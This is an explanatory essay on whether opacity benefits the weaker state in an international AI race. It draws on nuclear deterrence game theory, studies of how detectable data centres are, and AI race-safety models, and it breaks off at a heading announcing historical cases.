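# Does secrecy help the state that is behind in an AI race?

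## What can a trailing state hide, and what would count as a benefit?

States compete in artificial intelligence (AI) because they expect it to bring military and economic power, and they keep much of what they build secret from one another. The *trailing state* is the one with weaker AI capability, and the *leader* is the one with stronger capability. The *capability gap* between them is usually given as the number of months by which the trailing state's best model lags a comparable model from the leader. Most current writing treats the United States as the leader and China as the trailing state, with a gap that the US government can only estimate.

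The leader has to estimate the gap, and the trailing state can influence that estimate. A state practices *opacity* when it withholds information about its capabilities, whether by staying silent, refusing inspection or making misleading claims. Opacity may make a rival hesitate to attack, but it may also make the rival fear the worst about those capabilities. Most of the theory and evidence comes from nuclear weapons, where governments first faced the problem.

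### What a state can hide

Developers of *open-weight models* publish the trained parameters, so outsiders can run and test the models. A state whose companies release such models shows its rivals a good part of what it can do, but not the models that stay inside the laboratory. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that outsiders can estimate data-centre capacity from satellite images and open sources, but have far more trouble learning which algorithms run there and how capable the resulting systems are. This becomes harder if developers keep their best models internal for longer. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, notes that many tasks a model fails with little computation become feasible when it has more time to reason, so testers who use too little computation will underrate even a model they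 can run.

Computing power is harder to hide because the chips draw electricity and give off heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a site must be before the usual detection methods miss it. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look odd on a building of its size. One satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. At the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container.

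Those figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state deliberately conceals its sites, no one can rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They base their rough ceiling on production figures. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, and further tracing might reduce the remainder to about a million. That million covers the whole world, so any one state's hidden share is presumably smaller. The 10-megawatt limit also rests on a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may well do better. They could combine satellite images with inspections of suspect sites and the records of firms that supply data centres, both of which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends.

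A state could also try to hide a data center on the seabed or in a mine. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a seabed site of 100,000 H100-equivalents is feasible, but so slow and expensive to build that it makes sense only for an operator who values concealment above price and performance. A site in a mine would be much easier to maintain, and its builders could pass off the digging as ordinary mining or civil works.

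A state's chips limit what it can train, and its methods determine how much it gets out of them. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of Soviet spying on the American atomic bomb project, distinguishes kinds of knowledge by how easily they spread. Abstract ideas spread most easily, and two different spies gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb. Engineering detail is harder to pass on because there is so much of it; Soviet spies handed over about 10,000 pages. Tacit skill, such as a researcher's feel for which experiments are worth running, hardly spreads at all. A trailing state can therefore expect to keep its tacit skill to itself for longer than its ideas. A rival may also find the ideas independently, and Pruet and colleagues raise the possibility that AI will speed this up.

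Military use leaves even fewer traces. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they assimilate it, which no test of a public model can measure. Intentions are the hardest to observe. Baliga and Sjöström's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008) distinguishes hard information, which an inspector can verify, from soft information, which an inspector cannot. For example, an inspector could count the chips in a building but could not verify what the government means to do with them.

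A state can use *selective disclosure*, revealing some facts, such as test results, while withholding others, such as methods or locations. The United States tried this with the Smyth Report, an official account of the atomic bomb project published within days of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. The report left out what its editors thought most sensitive, but Soviet engineers still used it as a checklist of problems to solve, and spies supplied some of what it omitted.

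### Four kinds of conduct

"Secrecy" covers at least four things a trailing state might do, and they do not all push the leader's estimate the same way.

The mildest form of concealment is silence. The state publishes and claims nothing, which widens the range of possibilities the leader must consider without necessarily raising or lowering its estimate. Every state does this to some degree. The political scientist James Fearon observes in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that governments rarely publicise their war plans.

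Refusing inspection is different because the leader can see the refusal and has to interpret it. The trailing state may be hiding a strong capability or the lack of one, or it may only be protecting unrelated secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that an inspection open enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets, and that this trade-off is a main reason why arms control fails. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the same concern about AI data centres on military bases, where inspectors could learn sensitive information unrelated to the agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests keeping the largest training clusters away from the computers that run military AI as a fairly cheap remedy. A state that had done this would find it harder to justify refusing inspection.

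Bluffing strength means making claims or staging displays that raise the rival's estimate of the state's strength. The Soviet Union purportedly flew the same aircraft over its parades more than once by looping them back beyond the horizon. Its later claims about missiles are the better-known example. The rival may discover a bluff, which is a risk that silence does not carry.

Hiding a real advance lowers the rival's estimate of the trailing state's strength. Fearon's example is Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought their army was almost certain to win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. His estimate was better informed, because Japan had superior intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. Japan offered compromises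 over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia made no real concessions because it was confident that so weak a country would not dare to fight. Japan could not easily correct this mistake, because Russia had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. Secrecy preserved Japan's surprise attack, but it also helped prevent a settlement that Japan would have accepted instead of war.

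### Why hidden facts can lead to conflict

*Private information* is what one side knows about itself and the other can only estimate, such as how a government's unreleased model performed last week. Fearon asks why states go to war when fighting is costly and there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer. Suppose two states dispute something worth $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, each expects $30 from fighting, so any split that gives both more than $30 is better than war. If both are certain they will win, each expects $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

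In this example, a deal is possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 1.4. A leader that underrates its rival, as Russia did, raises that sum, whereas overrating the rival lowers it and leaves more room for a deal.

Rival states can't rely on each other's claims about their strength, because each has a motive to lie. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or conceal it to avoid becoming a target. If an announcement reliably softened the leader's demands, every trailing state would make it, strong or weak, and the leader would learn to ignore it. A trailing state that has made a breakthrough and wants to be believed needs evidence that a bluffer could not produce, such as a model that outsiders can test.

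A *preventive attack* is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, not to stop an imminent attack. A leading state attacks preventively if, for example, it sabotages a rival's data centres because it expects to be behind in two years. On Fearon's account, the attacker fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the rival is stronger, even if it does not expect to be invaded.

This fear stems from a *commitment problem*, which arises when a state cannot bind itself not to exploit an advantage later. In 1914, Russia could not credibly promise Austria-Hungary restraint in the Balkans once its army had finished growing. Fearon's model of the problem contains no secrets. Both sides know the balance of power today and tomorrow, and the declining one may still attack, so openness alone would not remove the danger. In an AI race, the danger relevant to opacity is mostly that the leader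 will strike to keep its rival behind. Much of the writing on AI instead casts the trailing state as the attacker, striking before the leader's advantage becomes permanent.

### The case for each side

The argument that secrecy protects the weak is that a stronger state can attack or threaten a rival at little risk if it is certain the rival cannot hit back. *Deterrence by doubt* means discouraging an attack by leaving a rival unsure whether a state is weak or strong. Baliga and Sjöström describe an earlier model by the economist Joel Sobel in which weak countries gain from ambiguity for this reason, while strong ones dislike it because they can no longer tell which countries are weak. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a study of countries with nuclear programmes but no assembled weapons, lists doubt as one of three ways such a country can deter. Pruet and colleagues concede part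 of the argument, that a clear view of a rival can encourage adventurism because it makes a state more confident of victory.

Their paper also gives the opposing argument. A government that sees its rival poorly may fear threats that do not exist and strike first, and arms-control agreements included transparency measures partly to prevent this. Officials responsible for a country's safety have reason to prefer a *worst-case assessment*, an estimate of what the rival could have, to an estimate of what it most probably has. On this view, secrecy harms the trailing state because its rival overestimates its strength. *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen, 2012) compared a model in which a state can arm in secret with one in which inspectors can check. It found that deterrence by doubt was efficient for the two sides together only under limited conditions, and that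 in other circumstances ambiguity led to arming and conflict. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* leans toward the same view, but it acknowledges that a country might become more alarmed after learning more about a rival's AI.

### Better off than what?

A trailing state that keeps secrets and escapes attack has not necessarily escaped because of its secrecy. The state benefits from secrecy only if it does better than it would have done, equally far behind, if the leader had known its position.

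The comparison covers four outcomes: the chance that the leader attacks, the terms the trailing state gets in a bargain, the speed at which the leader races, and the risk of an accident that harms both. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of races for risky technologies, gives accidental escalation of a crisis and uncontrolled spread of the technology as examples of such harm. The leader's speed affects the risk of an accident because a state in a hurry may skimp on safety. Two terms from models of races describe how strong that temptation is. *Decisiveness* is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. *Enmity* is how much worse off a state is if its rival wins safely than if it wins safely itself.

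Opacity can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. Slightly better trade terms would not make up for a large increase in the risk of attack. The table compares the true gap with the gap the leader believes exists.

| | Leader believes the gap is large | Leader believes the gap is small |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap is truly large** | The leader is right. It has little reason to hurry, but it can offer poor terms and attack at low risk. | The leader overrates its rival. It may hesitate to attack and offer better terms, or it may race harder, take more risks with safety and consider a preventive attack. |
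| **Gap is truly small** | The leader underrates its rival. It may relax and leave time to catch up, or offer too little and stumble into a fight it expects to win. | The leader is right. It offers better terms and respects its rival's strength, but it races, and it may consider a preventive attack. |

The benefit of secrecy is measured by comparing outcomes within a row, where the true gap is the same. Secrecy doesn't change that gap on the day; it can only move the leader from the correct belief about it to the mistaken one. Comparing outcomes down a column would credit secrecy with the advantages of being strong.

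In the lower row, opacity gives the trailing state time and the advantage of surprise, but denies it the respect its strength would have earned. This is roughly what happened to Japan. Opacity helps only if the leader takes silence for weakness. A leader that habitually assumes the worst will assume the gap is small whatever the truth is, so a state close behind gains little by hiding.

The two positions disagree mainly about the upper right-hand cell, where a weak state passes for a strong one. The leader's mistaken belief can deter an attack or provoke one, and which it does seems to depend largely on when the leader thinks the rival will be strong. Attacking looks dangerous if the leader believes the rival could retaliate today, but waiting looks dangerous if it believes the rival will be able to do so next year. A rumour of an unreleased model can easily encourage both beliefs, since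 an AI system that is useful now may also help to build its successor.

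## Can doubt about its strength protect a weaker state?

*How (and When) to Communicate with Enemies* (Sobel, 1992) uses an example of two armed countries to show how doubt can keep the peace. The country with the larger stock of weapons is certain to win if it attacks, while an attack by the other would fail and leave it much worse off. If each country knew the other's stock, the better-armed one would attack, but when neither knows, both may decide not to risk it.

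Sobel then lets both countries prove how many weapons they have. A well-armed country wants to do so, because proof deters any rival too weak to win. Once well-armed countries disclose, a country that shows nothing looks poorly armed, so eventually everyone discloses. One of the two will then attack in almost all circumstances, because no doubt remains. Before they know which will be stronger, both countries would therefore prefer that neither could prove its strength.

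Countries in Sobel's model can't change the size of their stocks, but a real trailing state can build more weapons, and its decision depends partly on what the leading state can see. Baliga and Sjöström's model includes this choice and is the strongest case for opacity.

### A game about arming in secret

Everyone knows that the leader has advanced weapons. The trailing state starts without them, and the game then runs as follows:

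1. Each side learns its own character. The leader learns how much it would gain from an attack. The trailing state learns whether it is normal or "crazy", a label for a government that might, for example, share its weapons with terrorists.
2. The leader can send a message, which costs nothing and commits it to nothing.
3. The trailing state decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. Only the trailing state learns the result.
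4. The trailing state admits or refuses inspectors. They never make mistakes about weapons, but they cannot detect character.
5. The leader decides whether to attack.

The table gives the leader's payoff first and the trailing state's second, leaving out what the trailing state spends on weapons and inspections.

| | Trailing state is armed | Trailing state is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader attacks** | a − c, −α + γ | a, −α |
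| **Leader does not attack** | −d, δ | 0, 0 |

The leader gains *a* from an attack but loses *c* if its rival is armed. If it leaves an armed rival alone, it loses *d*, which is higher if the rival is crazy. The trailing state loses *α* if it is attacked, and weapons reduce that loss by *γ*. Weapons are worth *δ* in peacetime, which is zero for a normal state and positive for a crazy one.

Leaders differ in how much they gain from an attack (*a*). A dove has a negative *a* and would rather not attack even an unarmed rival. A hawk gains so much that it attacks even a rival it knows to be armed. An opportunist attacks an unarmed rival but not an armed one, so only its decision depends on what inspectors find.

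Assume for now that the leader's opinion of its rival's character stays fixed. If *p* is the chance that the rival is armed, an attack brings the leader *a* − *pc* on average and restraint brings −*pd*, so the leader attacks if *a* exceeds *p*(*c* − *d*). Let *c* be 2, *d* be 0.5 and *a* be 0.5. If the leader thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is armed, *p*(*c* − *d*) is 0.6 and it holds back. At 20%, *p*(*c* − *d*) is 0.3 and it attacks. The break-even chance is one in three, so a rival that is probably unarmed can still be safe if the leader puts the chance that it is armed above that.

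### Why doubt can replace weapons

Baliga and Sjöström first consider full disclosure. The trailing state admits inspectors if it has weapons, so the leader can infer from a refusal that it has none. An opportunistic leader attacks only if the trailing state is unarmed, which gives that state a strong reason to arm. In this outcome, both normal and crazy states always start a weapons programme.

Under full ambiguity, the trailing state never admits inspectors. Weapons the leader cannot see do not change its decision whether to attack, so they help a normal state only if the leader attacks anyway. Doubt also deters some of the opportunists, which makes an attack less likely. A normal state therefore has less reason to arm, and for a range of arming costs it arms only some of the time.

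Suppose the leader's gain is equally likely to lie anywhere between −0.5 and 2. With *c* and *d* as before, 20% of leaders are doves, 60% opportunists and 20% hawks. An unarmed state loses 1 if attacked, and an armed state loses 0.5. If the leader can see whether the state is armed, it attacks an unarmed state 80% of the time and an armed one 20% of the time, so weapons reduce the state's average loss by 0.7, from 0.8 to 0.1. If the leader can't see this and the chance that the state is armed is 40%, it attacks 56% of the time whether the state has weapons or not. Weapons then reduce the state's average loss by only 0.28, from 0.56 to 0.28.

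Benson and Wen point out that if doubt protects a state so well that it needn't arm, nobody has reason to believe that it has armed, and the doubt disappears. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, the doubt persists because two opposing pressures balance. If trailing states rarely armed, leaders would attack more often and weapons would become worth having. If they armed often, leaders would hold back and weapons would hardly be worth the money. When a working weapon costs 0.28, the pressures balance at the 40% chance in the example.

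Baliga and Sjöström argue that a weaker state can keep the leading state guessing about whether it has weapons without choosing at random whether to build them. If the leading state doesn't know what a weapons programme would cost its rival, it can't tell whether the rival decided one was worth building.

### Who gains from the doubt

The leader can gain from its rival's secrecy, because it faces fewer armed rivals. Doves and hawks never lose by it, since neither would use an inspector's findings. Opportunists avoid some armed rivals but also make mistakes that inspections would have prevented. Whether they gain overall depends on the price of weapons:

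- If weapons are so expensive that a normal state would not arm even in the open, secrecy prevents nothing and the leader is better off with inspections. The usual case for inspections is right here.
- At intermediate prices, secrecy prevents enough arming to benefit every kind of leader.
- If weapons are cheap, the trailing state will very probably arm either way, and at least some opportunists prefer to know.

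Doubt about its strength can protect a trailing state that has no weapons, because some opportunists hold back. If the state does have weapons, doubt makes an attack more likely, because some opportunists attack a rival they would have left alone had they known it was armed. In the example, secrecy lowers the chance of an attack on an unarmed state from 80% to 56%, but raises it for an armed state from 20% to 56%.

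Which effect is larger depends partly on how often weapons programmes succeed. The next table continues the example, using the leader with a gain of 0.5. Weapons still cost 0.28 for each success, and the trailing state's results include that cost.

| Programme succeeds | Trailing state, in the open | Trailing state, in secret | Leader, in the open | Leader, in secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | −0.42 | −0.56 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
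| 50% of the time | −0.59 | −0.56 | 0 | −0.20 |

If programmes nearly always succeed, secrecy helps the leader and hurts the trailing state, which would do better to arm and show it. If programmes often fail, secrecy helps the trailing state by hiding its failures, so the leader loses its chance to attack when they happen.

Baliga and Sjöström find a third outcome, in which the leader's message matters. Most opportunists send a tough message, in effect demanding inspections. The trailing state responds by trying to arm, and it admits inspectors if it succeeds. Doves and hawks send a conciliatory message, after which the trailing state arms less often and admits no inspectors. Hawks do this only to keep their target weak before they attack. This outcome breaks down if hawks are too common compared with doves, because the trailing state stops believing conciliatory messages. It also requires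 weapons to be cheap enough that some opportunists want inspections.

Benson and Wen think such benefits are rare in practice. Only four countries (India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections, and the major powers consistently urge others to join. If secrecy often kept weak states from arming, the powers that most want to prevent them from arming would presumably encourage secrecy sometimes. In Benson and Wen's model, inspections lead to peace more often than ambiguity does.

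### Why the strong might stay silent

Sobel's account of disclosure includes the main theoretical objection to deterrence by doubt, which economists call *unraveling*. Suppose a state has between zero and ten warheads and can prove the number. If the leader assumes that a silent state has five on average, every state with more than five will prove it. The leader can then infer that a silent state has five or fewer, and its estimate drops to between two and three. States with three, four or five now prove their numbers too. This continues until only states with no warheads stay silent, so silence no longer protects them.

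This result does not arise in Baliga and Sjöström's model, because an inspector can verify that a state has weapons but not whether it is crazy. In their ambiguous outcome, the leader takes a state that unveils weapons to be crazy, because a crazy state gets more out of keeping its weapons in peacetime and so has more to gain if unveiling them prevents an attack. Suppose that the leader loses 3 by leaving weapons in crazy hands, instead of the average of 0.5. The threshold for attacking an armed rival then falls from 1.5 to −1, and even a mild dove would attack. A normal state with weapons therefore stays silent, so silence no longer indicates weakness.

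There is some evidence that governments reason this way. Baliga and Sjöström quote a North Korean vice foreign minister who told visiting American scientists that a report of North Korean nuclear weapons might cause the United States to act against his country.

The reply works only if the leader fears a crazy rival's weapons more than it fears fighting an armed state. Otherwise, showing weapons always makes an attack less likely, and unraveling returns. Even when the condition holds, full disclosure and full ambiguity are both possible outcomes, and the theory doesn't predict which one two real states will settle into. A strong state may also stay silent for a simpler reason that is not in the model. A leader with good intelligence doesn't have to draw conclusions from silence, so the strong state can say nothing and rely on the leader's spies and satellites to detect its strength.

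### China's uncounted warheads

Unlike the United States, China does not publish the size of its nuclear stockpile, which it has kept secret for decades. It does display some of its weapons. Adevărul's *Planurile nucleare ale Chinei pentru 2026* describes a parade in September 2025 at which China showed land-based, air-launched and sea-based nuclear weapons together for the first time.

In 2011, this silence led to a large disagreement over how many warheads China had. Established estimates ran from 80 to 400. Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist who taught at Georgetown University, had spent three years with his students studying the tunnels where China hides its missiles, which Chinese state television had said were more than 3,000 miles long. According to The Fiscal Times' *Georgetown Students Expose China's Nuclear Weapons Secrets* (2011), Karber argued from the extent of the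 tunnels and the growing deployment of missiles that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads. His study reached senior Pentagon officials and prompted a congressional hearing before he released it.

Kristensen (2011), in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, answered with an estimate of China's nuclear material. Building 3,000 warheads would take 9 to 12 tons of plutonium and 45 to 75 tons of highly enriched uranium, but China had about 1.8 tons of plutonium and 16 tons of highly enriched uranium. That plutonium was enough for at most 450 to 600 warheads. Since states hold some material in reserve and also need missiles and aircraft to carry the warheads, Kristensen put the actual number at about 240.

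The high figures also had poor sources. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis and his colleague Gregory Kulacki traced one of Karber's numbers, 2,350 warheads, from Chinese blogs to a 1995 discussion on an internet bulletin board (Lewis, *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber*, Arms Control Wonk, 2011). The discussion drew on a Hong Kong magazine article, whose author had apparently adapted figures an American had published in 1986. In *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue*, Kulacki (2011) found that a revised version of Karber's slides still relied on the same magazine.

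Karber defended himself in a radio interview, WHQR's *Team Ignites Debate Over China's Nuclear Tunnels* (2011). He said that he did not know how many warheads China had, and that the low estimates assumed it had stopped making weapons material in 1991. He added that China had built a reserve reactor under a mountain, with 21 kilometres of tunnels, without outsiders knowing about it for 25 years. He had a point about how much a state can hide underground, but his critics were much closer on the number of warheads. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* cites a Pentagon report that puts the stockpile still in the low 200s in 2020.

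The episode fits unraveling badly, because hardly anyone in Washington took China's silence to mean that it had few warheads or none. Most analysts relied on other evidence, such as plutonium production, and the few who read something into the secrecy thought it might conceal thousands of weapons. The US government had overestimated China's arsenal before. Kristensen recalls that in 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that China had 360 warheads and expected it to have 818 by 1994, a build-up that never took place.

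Evidence that the silence protected China is weaker. Nobody doubted that China had nuclear weapons, so an attacker's main question was whether it could destroy them all before China fired back. The tunnels matter much more to that question than the total number of warheads does. Hui Zhang argues in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"* that the tunnels were meant to protect a few hundred weapons from a first strike. Kulacki told The Fiscal Times that better protection might even let China manage with fewer warheads. China also let the world know that the tunnels existed. Space War's *US experts skeptical over report on China nuclear force* quotes a Pentagon suggestion that such disclosures might "send signals on the credibility of its limited nuclear arsenal." This selective disclosure, which revealed the tunnels but hid what was in each of them, probably did more to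 deter an attack than silence about the total.

The uncertainty also worked against China. In January 2013, President Obama signed a defence bill that required US Strategic Command to report on whether conventional and nuclear forces could neutralise the tunnels and their contents, according to a Defense News article reproduced by the China Speakers Bureau. The Washington Free Beacon reported that an earlier version also required an alternative analysis of China's nuclear programme, modelled on a 1970s review that had accused the CIA of underestimating the Soviet Union. Congress would have had less reason to order a study if it had known what the tunnels held, though ordering a study is a much less serious step than planning an attack.

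China's record also only partly fits the claim that doubt replaces weapons. For decades China kept its arsenal small and the number of warheads secret, as the theory would predict. But Beijing has always professed a policy of keeping only enough warheads to retaliate, which would also explain the small arsenal. China then expanded its arsenal without becoming more open about the total, so Beijing evidently no longer considered a small arsenal sufficient, whatever protection doubt had given it. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 600 warheads. Choi (2026), in *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*, reports a count of 620 by the Swedish institute SIPRI.

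### What would it mean to be armed with AI?

In Baliga and Sjöström's game, a state either has weapons or does not, and an inspector can tell which, but AI capability comes in degrees. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that real weapons programmes also proceed in steps, and that a state partway through them may be especially exposed to attack. A nuclear programme at least has a recognisable last step, whereas an AI programme has no obvious point at which the leading state would conclude that it is too late to attack.

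A trailing state is "armed" for the purpose of deterrence only if it could make an attack fail or make the attacker suffer for it. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* lists this ability as the first requirement of deterrence. The others are some chance that the state will carry out its threat, and the attacker's belief that it can avoid the punishment by not attacking. An AI system might meet the first requirement if it could disable the leader's power grid or direct a swarm of drones against its ships. Even a very advanced model does not meet it by writing excellent software or speeding up research.

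A system that can retaliate raises *c*, the leader's loss from attacking. One that could give its owner great power later raises *d*, the leader's loss from leaving it alone. Doubt deters an attack only while *c* is larger than *d*. If the example's numbers are reversed, so that *c* is 0.5 and *d* is 2, a 40% chance that the rival has such a system lowers the threshold to −0.6. A leader that gained nothing else from attacking would then attack, and it would be more willing to do so the more likely it thought the rival was to have the system. A hidden nuclear arsenal mostly raises *c*, but a hidden AI model could easily raise *d* more than *c*.

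To deter an attack, a hidden model must also be usable after one. China can drive a missile out of a tunnel and fire it, but a model needs chips and electricity. Engineers can store copies of its parameters on a few disks anywhere and still be unable to run it on a large scale after an attack. A leading state that could destroy most of its rival's data centres might therefore fear retaliation less than the hidden model's quality would suggest. The trailing state would be safer if it had already installed the system in its weapons or kept enough dispersed computing power to run it.

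The leader in an AI race would have to guess both whether a hidden model exists and how much damage it could do. Nuclear weapons are different because everyone knows roughly what a warhead does to a city, so a government need not see a particular one to fear it. The trailing state could demonstrate its model, but that might show the leader which weaknesses to repair. Japan faced the same problem in 1904, when revealing its war plan to prove its strength could have helped Russia prepare for the attack.

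The leader's best guide to a hidden foreign model is probably its own models. If the trailing state is behind, the leader has already built something comparable and has had months to learn what it can do and prepare defences. A nuclear warhead of an old design still destroys a city, but the leader may already have fixed the flaws that a cyber weapon built on last year's AI was meant to exploit. Doubt would protect the trailing state better if the leader thought its rival might have taken a different path and developed something the leader had never tested.

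A trailing state can also try to deter rivals by showing what it could build. In 1977, the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč announced that his country's industry and research could meet the needs of its armed forces, and warned that an attack would lead Yugoslavia to build nuclear weapons. His threat depended on other governments knowing about that capacity. A state with many chips and skilled engineers could issue a similar warning about military AI, and it would have reason to let the leading state see at least some of those resources.

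## Does secrecy make both sides race less safely?

A leading state that cannot see how strong its rival is may build faster and test less, even if it never considers attacking. If this causes an accident that crosses borders, the trailing state suffers too. Researchers who have modelled such races disagree about whether rivals take more risk when they can see each other's capabilities or when they can't.

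### A race without luck

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 minus enmity. When enmity is 0.9, a team values a rival's safe success at only 0.1, which is hardly better than a disaster.

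The teams' choices depend on what they know. If each knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners to have a chance and strong ones can afford to be careful. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team looks at its lead over the runner-up. It picks the highest safety at which the runner-up still gains nothing by taking more risk to overtake it, so a small lead means little safety. The formulas for two teams give these chances of a disaster:

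| Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

These percentages are useful for comparisons across each row, not as forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues stress that information adds to the danger, and secrecy does halve the risk in the bottom row, but openness is safer in the top row.

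The bottom row has these values because under secrecy the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak, while in the open the winner is dangerous whenever the runner-up is close behind. Doubling μ roughly halves the chance of a close race but cuts the chance that both teams are weak to a quarter.

The safest column describes teams that don't know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. No state can choose that position as a policy, because it would still know its own test results even if it hid them from a rival. For a trailing state, the useful comparison is between the last two columns.

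### Adding luck

In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager drop that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Two states compete, each with a capability *x* between 0 and μ, which stands for what it already has, such as its wealth and military budget. Each chooses a safety level *s*, and its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The chance that state *i* beats state *j* follows a logistic contest function:

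P(*i* wins) = e^(*m* × *kᵢ*) ÷ (e^(*m* × *kᵢ*) + e^(*m* × *kⱼ*))

A state's chance of winning depends only on its lead in performance and on decisiveness, *m*, which determines how much that lead matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and 99% when *m* is 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and high when a new technology is the next version of an existing one. By that reasoning, a race to train a larger model of a familiar kind is more decisive than a race to find a new method.

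The payoffs are the same as before. With enmity written as η, state *i* expects

*sᵢ* × P(*i* wins) + (1 − η) × *sⱼ* × P(*j* wins).

Each state therefore has two reasons to care about safety. It wants its own system to work if it wins and, to a lesser extent, its rival's system to work if it loses.

Risk generally rises with decisiveness, *m*. If a small lead hardly affects who wins, neither state gives up safety to get one, and as *m* approaches zero both choose full safety. Whether secrecy or openness is safer also depends on *m*. In a simulation with μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

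For these values, the advantage of secrecy eventually fades again as *m* grows. In the limit, the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues, whose formulas give a risk of about 49.5% with or without secrecy (middle row of the table). Secrecy keeps a large advantage at very high decisiveness only if μ is larger (bottom row).

### Why decisiveness changes the answer

When rivals learn each other's capabilities and find they are far apart, the race becomes safer, because the weaker one sees that cutting safety is futile and the stronger one has less need to do it. If they find they are close, both cut safety to get ahead, which makes the race more dangerous. The overall effect of openness therefore depends on how bad the close races are.

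Decisiveness matters most in close races. When two states are exactly level, lowering safety by 0.01 raises a state's chance of winning by *m*/4 percentage points, which is 5 points when *m* is 20 and half a point when *m* is 2. Given the payoffs above, two states that know they are level each choose a safety of 2 ÷ (η*m*), up to the maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, they choose full safety when *m* is below about 2.2. Their safety falls to 0.37 when *m* is 6 and 0.11 when *m* is 20. A modest fall in decisiveness therefore removes much of the danger from an open race between equals.

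When states can't see each other, a change in decisiveness, *m*, affects their choices less, because neither knows that the race is close and so neither expects a small cut in safety to decide it. Weak states keep cutting corners because they assume they are probably behind. As *m* falls, luck lets these states win more often, so secrecy becomes more dangerous than openness when *m* is low.

### What would the trailing state itself get?

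The chance of a disaster matters to everyone, but a trailing state choosing between secrecy and openness would consider its own payoff. That payoff is easiest to calculate when decisiveness is extremely high, because the leader then always wins. The trailing state can gain only if the leader's system works, so its payoff is 1 − η times the leader's safety.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 1 and enmity is 0.9. If capabilities are private, the leader chooses a safety level of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9), or about 0.53, whatever its rival's capability. If they are public, it chooses the gap between the two capabilities divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 1.

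| Trailing state's capability | Leader's safety if the gap is known | Trailing state's payoff if the gap is known | Trailing state's payoff if it is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.089 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.056 | 0.053 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.011 | 0.053 |

A trailing state does much better under secrecy if it is close behind, but better in the open if it is far behind, because a leader that can see the gap knows it has time to be careful. The break-even gap is about 0.47. It falls to 0.33 if enmity is only 0.5, so openness suits more trailing states when the rivals dislike each other less.

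These payoffs are calculated from the limiting formulas, and Emery-Xu and colleagues do not draw the conclusion themselves. The table compares both capabilities being public with both being private, so it can't show what one state would gain by disclosing its position while everything else stayed the same.

Still, the result conflicts with deterrence by doubt, because here a weak state wants the leader to know it is weak. If trailing states could prove their position, Sobel's unraveling would happen in reverse, with those furthest behind proving theirs first and the leader taking silence as a sign that its rival was close.

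Proving weakness is difficult, however. A state can show its rival a model, but it can't easily show that it has no better one, or no hidden computing site where it could train one.

### Four cases from history

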